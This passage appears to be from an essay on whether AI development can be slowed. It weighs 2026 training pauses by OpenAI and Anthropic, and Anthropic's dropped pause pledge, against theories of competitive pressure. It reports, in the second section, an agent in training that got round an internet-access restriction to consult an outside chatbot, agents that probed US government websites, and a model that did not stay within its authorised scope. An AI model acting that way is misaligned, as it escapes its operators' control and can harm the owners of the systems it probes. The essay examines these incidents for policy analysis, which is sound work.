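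Averages across the economy could still mislead us about risk. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and people supervised the work, so the figure needs independent checking. If it is even roughly right, AI can spread very quickly inside the companies that build it, which need no new equipment or outside approval to use it. Slow adoption elsewhere would give hospitals and schools time to adapt but wouldn't slow the research that produces the next model.

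These figures offer little support yet for Kulveit and colleagues' argument, since an economy in which about a fifth of firms use AI still needs people. Low adoption today is also weak evidence against the argument, because it concerns what happens after AI can replace most workers.

### Pauses and a broken pledge

Companies can slow the development of AI, even when they want to release a model. In the summer of 2026, two of them stopped some of their training. Axios reported that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training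 environments for several weeks.

OpenAI stopped again in September. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in training had got round a restriction on internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that training run and said it would pause other training of its most capable models, along with tests and uses that involve tools, until it had better safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked this pause to incidents earlier in the summer, when agents probed US government websites. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

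These decisions refute the strongest claim of inevitability, since the training stopped when managers saw a danger and ordered a halt. The decisions also show that at least a short pause doesn't require a treaty or a new law.

We can learn less from them about competition. Dafoe's theory implies that a company that pauses alone will fall behind its competitors, but it can fall only so far behind in two weeks. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it lifted the hold on its largest run. A pause may even help a company commercially, since customers and governments are wary of a firm whose agents break into other people's computers. That would support what Narayanan and Kapoor say about self-driving cars, although in this case the firm acted only after the damage had become public.

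The September pause is a better test of Dafoe's theory, because it had no fixed end and rivals did not join it. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident in OpenAI's training run. If OpenAI withholds its models for many months and remains a leading company, competition is weaker than the theory suggests. If it resumes early and cites its rivals as the reason, that would support the theory.

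Anthropic's decision in February 2026 points more clearly to competition. Its new Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a promise not to continue development without adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor) and *The end of voluntary pauses* (Transformer) report that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The match manufacturers who put off switching to a safer compound were in a similar position.

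The comparison is inexact because a match manufacturer could estimate from his rivals' prices what the safer compound would cost him, whereas Anthropic had to guess what it would lose by pausing. It changed the policy before it had tried a long pause. Its decision therefore shows that the company believed it would lose ground to competitors if it paused, much as Noble's managers believed they had to buy numerical control. Fisher and Severini would add that such beliefs help create the pressure, because each company that refuses to stop gives the others a reason not to stop either.

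Anthropic's conduct also didn't simply follow its written policy. Six months after dropping the pledge, the company paused some of its training. Dropping the pledge had changed what outsiders could rely on, but managers could still stop training when they thought it wise. Similarly, a match factory worker whose employer switched to the safer compound for a few weeks would still have wanted the law, because the employer could switch back.
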